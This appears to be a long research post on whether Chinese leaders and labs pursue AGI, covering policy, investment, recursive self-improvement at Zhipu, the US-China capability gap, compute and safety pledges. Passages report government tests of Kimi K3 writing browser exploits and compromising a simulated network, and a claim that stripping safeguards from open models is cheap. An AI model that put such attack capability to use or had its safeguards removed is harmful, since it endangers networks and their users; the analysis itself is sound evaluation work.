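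The weakness of an argument from silence is that a government with a secret AGI programme would be silent too. Chan replies that officials haven't hidden the term. Several local governments use "AGI" in published policies, and the authorities let company founders talk about it constantly. This makes a cover-up of the whole subject unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a secret military programme.

Chan gives more weight to what Beijing does. It hesitated over importing Nvidia's H200 chips, when a government in a hurry would have bought all it could. It hasn't taken over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres to pool their compute. And it encourages labs to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, instead of guarding them as strategic secrets. All three choices are evidence against a crash programme, but weaker evidence against a slow one. A government that expected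 AGI in the late 2030s might well limit chip imports now so that its own chipmakers have customers. Washington hasn't taken over Microsoft's data centres either, yet Chan describes the United States as racing. China's support for open models may also not last. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that lab leaders felt no government pressure to close their models, even as press reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

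A comparison with China's own chip programme is more convincing. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Beijing was running a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips. Equipment makers get government support, Huawei coordinates a network of factories, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures". This is a recent example of what the Chinese state does when its leaders want a technology urgently, and analysts have found nothing similar for AGI. Economic and military needs are enough to explain the chip programme, as the Skeptic answered when the Believer treated it as a sign of AGI ambitions.

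In the same testimony, Chan said outright that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI". The February essay had said only that they didn't seem focused on it, and the evidence for Chan's stronger claim had weakened since then, because the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring pathways to AGI. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which fits both the plan's new wording and AGI's absence from its executive summary. In September, VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, still found officials preoccupied with control and with domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer.

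The Believer also argued that leaders and thinkers who fear AGI must believe it is possible. This argument has become more relevant since, because the *Qiushi* article on threats to human survival shows that at least some people who write for the Party now take the possibility seriously. But a person can take AGI seriously without wanting to build it, and the article contains no plan to do so.

### Ministries and local governments

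Ministries fund projects based on the leaders' phrases. After the Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能 in 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made it a focus of a new funding round. The projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, by 2025. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000. The ministry also grouped AGI with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The Skeptic added that an earlier national "megaproject" on AI had spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects.

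These budgets are good evidence of what the ministry thought at the time, because officials who expected a machine to overtake human experts within a few years would hardly have grouped it with the metaverse. The figures are old, however, and don't show what the ministry wants in late 2026. According to Chan, a think tank under the ministry published a report in January 2026 that explicitly discusses AGI, but a report costs much less than a data centre and is therefore weaker evidence of commitment.

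The Skeptic also used regulation as evidence. Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the public. This shows that the internet regulator would accept delay to keep control. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the licence covered public release and not research, so a lab could train a far more capable model while it waited.

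Local governments use the term more freely. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have all announced AGI initiatives. Heide reported that the city of Beijing planned to give its large-model teams priority access to compute, some of it from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei, and to improve their supply of training data. Chan finds that such documents use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes the label more seriously, treating Wuhan's effort to expose AI systems to real-world problems as part of "China's march to general AI".

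The label "AGI" is a poor guide to which Chinese projects aim at AGI. A city can call ordinary support for AI companies, such as a computing subsidy, an AGI policy because the leadership has used the phrase. Qian found that state-backed laboratories do the reverse and present research aimed at AGI as part of AI+. An analyst who counted documents containing the term would therefore include the city's subsidy and miss some of the laboratories' work.

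### Investors and the spending gap

Spending seems to be more reliable evidence than talk because it costs something. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion RMB of support for AI over five years. Officials from the main economic and technology ministries attended the event, as did the chief executive of the AI lab Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Alibaba then committed 380 billion RMB to cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its total capital spending from 2015 to 2024. The Skeptic converted both commitments to yearly amounts and compared them with American ones. The last row of the table comes from Chan's testimony.

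| Spender | Commitment | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China | 1 trillion RMB ($140 billion) over five years | $28 billion |
| Alibaba | 380 billion RMB ($52.4 billion) over three years | $17.5 billion |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture | As planned in early 2025 | $100 billion |
| Amazon | Spent in 2024 | $77.8 billion |
| Microsoft | Spent in 2024 | $75.6 billion |
| Google | Spent in 2024 | $52.6 billion |
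| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together | Planned for 2026 | $650 billion |

Alibaba's yearly figure was a third of what Google spent in 2024, and less than a tenth of the total for the three American companies. The Bank of China's money is hard to compare with these figures, because part of it is loans, bonds and leasing, and it also covers robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft. The Believer pointed out that the bank's chairman had named computing centres as a priority, but the Skeptic doubted that cautious state banks would gamble on AGI.

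These sums show that China was spending much less, but not why. The Believer blamed export controls and said that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if they could get the chips. The Skeptic answered that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Because those chips were scattered among many smaller, often underused clusters, the Skeptic concluded that what China really lacked was belief in AGI. That conclusion goes too far, because the scattering shows only that nobody with authority over all those chips was concentrating them. Even a founder who was certain that AGI was near would have had no way to collect other companies' hardware.

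Later events have weakened the Skeptic's point about private investors the most. In early 2025 Zhipu had received $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. No major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, with the possible exception of DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. But DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its first outside round, which closed in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026). Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong that January, raised another $5 billion in September, according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* (2026).

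People don't have to believe in AGI to buy Zhipu's shares, because the company's growth would attract them anyway. Revenue from its developer platform in the first half of 2026 was about 28 times what it had been a year earlier, according to National Business Daily's *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (2026). The price investors paid for new Zhipu shares also fell by more than half in two months, from HK$1,588 each in July to HK$714 in September. Whatever their reasons, investors have given labs that do believe in AGI the money to pursue it.

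### What the labs say and what they risk

Chinese founders have talked about AGI for years. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's destination was AGI, using the English acronym. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it the company's ultimate goal, arguing that wages make up half of the world's GDP. In autumn 2025 Wu added that AI would go on to surpass human intelligence and improve itself. But Baidu's Robin Li said that today's best AI was far from AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, prefers to stress practical problems.

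Statements like these are weak evidence by themselves, because AGI is also a good slogan for hiring researchers and raising money. A founder who talks about AGI may mean it, or may simply be using the industry's language, some of which is borrowed from the West. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a Chinese online guide to AGI that draws overwhelmingly on sources from Silicon Valley and elsewhere in the West. In the guide's ranking of AI leaders, the highest-placed person based in China is Robin Li, in ninth.

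The remarks that leaked from DeepSeek in July 2026 are better evidence. A PDF presented as the transcript of Liang's four-hour online meeting with investors circulated on the Chinese internet, and The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translated selected answers. Bloomberg couldn't confirm that the document was authentic, but it reported that DeepSeek paused a new funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of his comments, which suggests they weren't entirely made up. Bloomberg had also reported in May that Liang was telling prospective investors much the same thing, according to *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* (2026). The general message is fairly reliable, but individual phrases and numbers are less so.

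In the leaked minutes, recounted in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang calls AGI DeepSeek's "main quest" and wants to put the vast majority of the company's resources into finding the upper limits of machine intelligence. The company had even considered closing its consumer products. Liang thinks the main unsolved problem is learning, because current models depend on people for high-quality data and can't keep acquiring knowledge by themselves. He admits his team doesn't yet know how to solve it. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

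This is more than a slogan because Liang was addressing investors, who usually want to hear about profits, and he told them that profits came second. He also supplied 40% of the 50-billion-RMB round himself, according to The Low Down, and few people would spend that much to support a marketing line. Yet Liang fits only half of ChinaTalk's definition of AGI-pilled. He is committed to the goal, but ChinaTalk found that he doesn't sound hurried, and his researchers rarely work overtime.

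The minutes also show why the question has to be answered separately for the state and the labs. Huawei apparently allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies. Chan testified that Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of one chip in that series in 2026, so the lab with the clearest AGI ambitions was getting roughly 2% of that number. Liang said his competitors needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could obtain some "noncompliant" ones, so the allocation partly reflects his own choice. Even so, a government racing to AGI through its most famous lab would probably have arranged for the lab to get more of these chips.

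Martin Chorzempa thinks Chinese firms are more committed to AGI than most observers believe. According to Thompson's interview, he also believes that the labs see themselves as fast followers, expecting American companies to solve the hard problems of alignment and security and planning to build on that work. This explains their lack of hurry, since a fast follower wants AGI as much as its rivals do but doesn't need to build it first. Yao said something similar about copying proven methods.

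Researchers at several labs may also expect less from AGI than Americans do. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), meaning that they expect machines to match people but not far surpass them. Wu's speech is a clear exception. If the impression is right about the others, it would help explain how a founder can discuss AGI for four hours without mentioning danger.

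A later article in The Wire China reported that two strong Chinese models released in 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, shocked observers who had thought that Chinese labs weren't focused on the frontier. The article said these observers had seen Beijing promoting practical uses of AI and wrongly assumed that the companies had the same priorities.

### AGI through robots

Outsiders may also misjudge Chinese ambitions because, as Qian argues, many Chinese scientists expect to reach AGI through robots. In their account, a system first needs several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. It then builds a "world model", which predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action. A robot body lets the system act, compare the outcome with the prediction and correct itself. By repeating this many times, the system keeps improving itself.

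Giving AI a body is appealing because it provides data from the physical world. Wu argues that a model trained on existing text and images can't go beyond what people have expressed, whereas the physical world keeps supplying something new. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered this line of research in China in the 1980s, describes three stages on the way to AGI: language models that interact with people, software agents that interact with virtual worlds, and robots that interact with the real world. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, also puts physical interaction at the last stage. Local governments have funded "boot camps" in which hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks and record the results.

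The theory also suits a country with few advanced chips. If AGI comes from robots, then factories and supply chains matter more than compute, and the process takes long enough for China to improve its chips. Scientists short of compute therefore have a motive to prefer the robot theory, though this doesn't mean that they are insincere or that the theory is wrong.

Qian also argues that the theory is reaching China's top leaders. The Five-Year Plan lists multimodal, agentic and embodied AI and "swarm intelligence", which closely matches how leading scientists had been describing the path to AGI. But the match could have other causes. The 2017 plan had already included swarm intelligence, and Qian accepts that officials who support robotics are probably thinking of China's shrinking workforce. Funding for humanoid robots is therefore as consistent with a response to ageing as with an AGI programme.

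Judging by the leaked minutes, the robot theory doesn't seem to describe every important lab. Liang called world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence. He expects AI research to become a process of "self-iteration" first, and AI systems to then work out how to handle the physical world. American labs expect nearly the same order. Qian had already noted that DeepSeek showed no clear interest in robots, and that Zhipu treated coding agents as central while its chief executive, Zhang Peng, described a brain with hands and feet. The theory is most common among senior academics and companies with large businesses outside AI. Those academics may have more influence on a five-year plan than Liang does, but DeepSeek and Zhipu are building frontier models now.

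### Coding agents and self-improvement

Qian gives two examples of laboratories that work on recursive self-improvement without calling it that. MiniMax uses AI heavily to write code, but a company with no interest in AGI could do the same. The Shanghai Innovation Institute's system is stronger evidence of intent to build AGI, since its purpose was to improve AI models. Neither example shows whether the people in charge expect the process to end in human-level AI.

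Qian warned against judging Chinese ambitions by whether the words "AGI" or "recursive self-improvement" appear in speeches and documents. That warning was sound, but within months, in September 2026, Zhipu told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it would develop "fully self-training" models, a term it defined as a loop of recursive self-improvement. Each new GLM model would learn in environments built by the previous one. The models would also generate and check much of their own training data, with people checking samples, and help improve the software that runs them, according to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*.

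A stock exchange filing is stronger evidence than an interview, because in it the company tells shareholders how it will spend their money. Zhipu said in its filing that 60% of the new funds, about HK$23.5 billion, would go to self-improvement, the next generation of ordinary base models, and the chips and data centres for training and running them. It didn't say how much was for self-improvement alone, although Chinese technology media reported that all of the 60% was.

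Five days after the filing, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, gave an example of what such work involves. An agent based on the company's GLM-5.3 model did most of the engineering needed to run a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, and tripled the speed of the system in two weeks, according to Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026). Tang said the agent got stuck mainly because messages such as "throughput fell by 20%" didn't identify which part had failed, and rarely because it couldn't write code. So engineers built quick checks that located each fault. In one case the agent found a software lock that the program never released, and fixing it cut the time spent moving data from over 30% of running time to under 1%. Each finished task can serve as a training exercise for the next model.

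Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, but that "the smallest loop" now existed. People still set the goals, built the tests and reviewed every high-risk change, as 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) reported. The 100,000 chips don't necessarily contradict the Skeptic's claim that nobody in China was building clusters of that size, because they were answering users' requests, which doesn't require chips to work together as closely as training a single model does.

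Zhipu's ambition is clearer than its progress. Li (2026) reported in November, in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, that Tang regards recursive self-improvement as a critical pathway to AGI but, unlike Liang in the leaked minutes, warns that it creates new risks for human oversight. The company told investors in August that it was still moving from coding tools towards agents, with "Autonomous AI" as the last of five stages. How soon it gets there depends partly on how good its models already are, because a weak model can do little to improve the next one.

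## How far behind Chinese AI is, and what the gap means

Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in spring 2026, trailed the best American models range from about two to eight months. DeepSeek's published test scores made V4 look about equal to American models that were two months old. But DeepSeek admitted in its technical paper to a gap of roughly three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own tests and reported a lag of about eight months (CAISI 2026). The gap looks much larger when measured by chips, while China appears to be ahead when measured by downloads.

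### From test scores to months

Testers measure the gap in months by giving many models the same benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) and combining each model's results into one score. The lag is the time between a Chinese model's release and that of the first American model that scored about as well.

CAISI combines results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches one as ability increases further. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures, giving equal weight to five fields. On this scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's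 odds were about 12 times V4's.

Some of the individual results show why DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
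| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek's report leaves out the last three tests, where V4 did worst. Developers have had little chance to train on the PortBench tasks, which CAISI keeps secret, or the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which few outsiders have seen. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw any results. For these reasons, eight months is the most reliable of the three figures for V4, although it still depends on how CAISI weighted its tests. The lag would probably have been shorter without the hacking tests.

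Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap between the two countries may be shrinking, but this comparison doesn't measure it directly.

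Measuring the lag in months is also imprecise, because one early or late release can change it considerably. The open models' four-month lag was equivalent to eight points on Epoch's index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were separated by about the same number of points, but came out some eight months apart.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. Such figures depend heavily on how many of the tests are nearly solved, so a 3% gap and an eight-month lag can describe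 the same two models. GPT-5.5 beat V4 by an average of about 3 percentage points on CAISI's five science and mathematics tests, and by about 35 on the last three tests in the table.

All these comparisons leave out models the public can't use, and leading American labs hold stronger models than the ones they have released. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from general release because of the danger. If an American lab finishes a model *m* months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab finishes an equally good one *n* months before release, the true lag is the published lag plus *m* minus *n*. Outsiders know neither number, but if American labs hold their models back for longer, the published figures understate the American lead.

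### Hacking tests and the danger of a five-month lag

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. But in Moonshot's own results on 35 benchmarks the company chose, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

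A week later, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published a narrower but more demanding comparison, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked K3 to write working attacks for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. But K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, so it could probably compromise a small, badly defended network if someone gave it a way in.

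The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap was somewhat larger on long attacks than on narrow skills.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that China was no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee 2026). Their report relied on an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

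That example implies a lag of about five months, close to the British figure. The chairs' concern makes more sense as one about availability. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and according to the report, stripping out its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in compute. An ability can be dangerous whether or not a better model exists elsewhere, so readers worried about misuse will ask when open models reach a dangerous level. How far ahead the best American model is by then matters to readers worried about American leadership.

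### Chips and data centres

The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in models. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

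Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the highest estimate and the rest of the count are right, China has almost 50% more compute than the middle estimate implies, but is still far behind.

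AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why its forecasters expected China to be only three to six months behind despite having a fifth as much compute as the US. Both countries divide their chips among many companies, so the gap depends on how much compute a single project gets. At the time, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China could catch up if it concentrated its chips in fewer projects.

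Chan put more emphasis on efficiency in his April testimony. Chinese labs build models that activate only some of their parts for each piece of text, and they store numbers less precisely to save memory. They also use smuggled chips, rent compute abroad and train models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation. But American labs also know the first two techniques. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* found no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's older Kimi K2 that China had an advantage in computational efficiency. Followers can also save compute because others have already found out what works.

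A lab's chip count is a poor guide to how good its current model is, but it may be a better guide to what the lab can do next. AI systems that do research need chips to run on and to carry out their experiments. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If AI takes over most AI research, a lab with a tenth of the compute will be able to run far fewer AI researchers, however good its models are.

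### Who uses Chinese models

China does best on adoption. Chan testified that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that developers were basing more new models on them. Alibaba's Qwen had replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular open model family. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast, capable and inexpensive. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that even American AI developers build products on Chinese open models, which complicates the usual story of Chinese labs copying American ones.

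The House investigators similarly found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. They also found that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one download can serve millions of customers or sit unused, and nobody downloads a closed model at all. Revenue, unlike downloads, puts American firms ahead. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. That figure understates Chinese influence, because people who run free models on their own computers pay the developer nothing. But it does show that most of the money for the next round of research is going to American labs. Licence terms for Chinese models may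 also become less generous, as some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### Why the same lag alarms one reader and not another

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the size of the leader's advantage depends on the expected speed of progress. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and the follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader. After *t* months, the leader's capability is proportional to 2^(t/d). The follower's capability equals the leader's *L* months earlier, so it is proportional to 2^((t − L)/d). Dividing the first by the second shows that the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d).

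| Lag *L* | Doubling every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 8 months | 2.5 | 4 | 16 |

With a six-month lag, the leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, but eight times as capable if it doubles every two months. Someone who expects steady progress thinks the doubling time will stay about the same, so a constant lag means a stable gap, while someone who expects AI to speed up AI research thinks the doubling time will shrink, so the gap will widen even if the lag never changes. Whether the lag is four months or eight also matters much more to the second person, because if capability doubles every two months, the leader is 4 times as capable with a four-month lag and 16 times as capable with an eight-month lag.

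The formula has two weaknesses. Capability has no natural unit, so it isn't clear what being eight times as capable would mean. The lag in months, *L*, may also change. It could grow if the leader's AI is good at research, and it would shrink if followers got better at copying.

Evidence supports both expectations about *d*. Epoch AI finds that its index of the best models has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first models that reason step by step appeared in September 2024. Models without that ability improved by only 6 points a year, so progress sped up once and then became steady again. Epoch's JS Denain told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that what OpenAI and Anthropic had published by September was not very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. But he was struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on the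 company's coding tool, Codex, was doubling every month. CFR suggested in the spring that the gap might already be widening because American firms were using AI to develop their next models.

For people who want American labs to slow down, the size of the gap during a slowdown may matter more than its size today. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this argument and calls such a slowdown "pacing". It divides Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic compute, talent and data, and those derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other means. If Chinese progress is mostly homegrown, American labs could lose six months of their lead in a six-month pause. If it depends mostly on American models, a pause would slow China as well.

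Analysts disagree about how much of China's AI progress is homegrown. The House report concludes that much of the apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Chan agrees that the distillation campaigns are serious but says they can improve a model only to a limited extent, and points to published Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise. Neither gives a percentage, so it's impossible to infer from the lag figures alone how quickly China would catch up during a pause.

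### Is the lead in models the right measure?

Jeffrey Ding and Kyle Chan place more weight on how widely a country uses AI. Ding argued in 2023 that analysts focus too much on who invents a technology and too little on diffusion, its spread through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century the United States was fairly weak at inventing but very good at using European advances in industry. The Soviet Union had many great scientists after the Second World War but struggled to spread their advances through its economy.

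Ding and Chan differ more in how they rate China. Ding found it middling at diffusion. As a rough measure of how many universities could train ordinary AI engineers, he counted those with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, and found about 100 in China and about 400 in the United States. Mobile payments had spread quickly in China because few people had credit cards and the technology required little skill, but cloud computing and industrial robots needed trained staff and older systems to build on.

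Chan thinks China is running several AI races at once, in efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots, and that its adoption strategy is working. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But Chan's evidence for adoption comes mostly from developers, many of them abroad, downloading Chinese models, so it doesn't show that an ordinary Chinese factory uses AI well, which was Ding's concern.

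The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how that could change. Cheap open models make it easier for factories to use AI, the factories generate data, and the data improve the next models. American chip controls aim mainly at the training of frontier models and are poorly suited to stopping this loop. Astral Codex Ten focuses more on the frontier, but it also predicts that China is most likely to dominate in applications.

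An AI safety researcher could accept all of this and still care more about the frontier. If an AI system can soon do AI research, its developer needs to use it well in only one industry, its own. The technologies in Ding's historical examples took decades to spread, and AI's spread through factories and hospitals may then come too late to matter. Ding's argument is much stronger for someone who expects AI to be another general-purpose technology than for someone who expects recursive self-improvement within a few years.

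### What both groups got wrong

A LessWrong post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, accused the forum's readers of underestimating China and never admitting it. Its appendix lists failed predictions. Connor Leahy, an advocate of AI safety, had said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Another person had written that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing to build AGI. The appendix also lists predictions by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, an anonymous forecaster and people on Twitter.

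Leahy replied that the line came from a podcast two years earlier, when only American companies were driving the race, and that the world had since got worse exactly as he had warned. Garrison, another writer listed in the post, said it had left out his context. He had pointed out that a 793-page report contained no evidence for a claim that China was racing to AGI, but had explicitly not claimed that China wasn't racing. When the post's author asked what would change his mind, Garrison suggested watching for large amounts of compute moving into projects that the government owned or had contracted.

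Other readers defended the predictions. One said that China still lacked compute and its leaders still valued control, so it still seemed unlikely to be the first to build an unsafe AGI. This reader added that everyone had expected China to be a fast follower. Another accepted that people had been wrong to think China too far behind to matter, and had been surprised that its AI was open. But this reader objected that the author had added a third claim, that slowing down in the West was pointless, which no failed prediction could prove.

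That reply seems the fairest. Leahy's remark now looks wrong, as he more or less conceded. The predictions about what China's leaders want have held up better, at least so far. The author was also looking for failures and linked only one post as an example of good forecasting, so the list can't show how often people on LessWrong were wrong about China. And the author overcorrected, writing in the comments that China had "obviously caught up", though CAISI's later tests showed it had not.

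At least one forecast from AI safety researchers has been fairly accurate. The AI Futures Project's forecast of three to six months is a little lower than CAISI's figure of eight but close to the British hacking figures. The reasoning behind the forecast has held up less well. In the project's scenario, China starts to concentrate its compute in 2026 and gathers most of it into a single national project. There is no sign that this has happened, and China seems to have stayed close anyway.

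Many China specialists were busy correcting exaggerated claims about Chinese AI. When *Asterisk* asked Ding in June 2023 for the most annoying misconception about Chinese AI, he said that people overestimated it. He described a cycle in which a new Chinese model would appear, commentators would panic, and then everyone would forget it. His example was Wu Dao 2.0, which had no paper and wasn't open to the public. He estimated that Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3.

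Ding also warned that copying was harder than it looked. OpenAI had made its models more useful by having people rate their answers and training the models to give the kinds of answers people preferred. The idea was simple, but Ding suspected that making it work took engineering knowledge that papers didn't provide. He had found no Chinese equivalent in a review of 26 models from 2020 to 2022. His view was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but within three years the lag had fallen to months, so Chinese labs must have acquired that knowledge or found ways around it.

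Ding's explanation for the lag has held up better than his expectation that it would continue. He said that labs at Alibaba and Tencent had to meet commercial targets, while OpenAI and DeepMind were free to experiment. DeepSeek, whose founder put profits second, resembled the kind of lab Ding thought China was missing. A specialist who studied the large technology companies would have had little reason to look at DeepSeek. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, hardly anyone had heard of it before its V3 model, and predicting its success would have meant saying that some unknown lab would do something great.

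One interview can't show what a whole profession thinks, but other observers were still underestimating Chinese labs when Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 came out in 2026.

The spread of open-weight models surprised people in both groups. Some on LessWrong had expected a secretive national project, and Ding had thought open-source methods were out of reach for Chinese companies. Paying attention to the labs' shortage of chips might have helped them foresee it, because a company that lacks the chips to run its model for the whole world can still publish the weights and let users supply the computers.

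## Whether Chinese AI safety work is what it appears to be

Nobody can recall an AI model once its weights are on the internet, so people outside China have a stake in how carefully Chinese developers test their open models. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a safety pledge, but observers disagree about whether it is evidence of such care. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) saw the pledge as showing "a surprising consensus" among leading Chinese and American developers. Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied in July 2025 by pointing to the government standard that ten of the signatories had helped prepare.

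The dispute is hard to settle because it merges four questions. The first is whether Chinese scientists and officials know about catastrophic risks and take them seriously. The second is whether Chinese researchers work on those risks. The third is what companies do in practice, since a firm can employ worried scientists and still release a model without testing it for anything dangerous. The fourth is how much priority the state gives to preventing catastrophe, which it may care about less than growth and its own security.

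### What the companies promised

The Chinese commitments were modelled on those made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, promised to guard against the most severe risks of frontier AI. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models to join them, although the organisers had approached others. Singer found that the Chinese and Seoul documents shared some identical wording but differed in substance.

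| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its dangers) | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about what models can and can't do | Yes | Yes |
| Red lines, and steps to take if a model crosses them | The core of the document | Absent |
| Security of data and critical infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed |
| Safeguards for open-source models | Not singled out | A specific promise |
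| Backing | British and South Korean governments | An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry |

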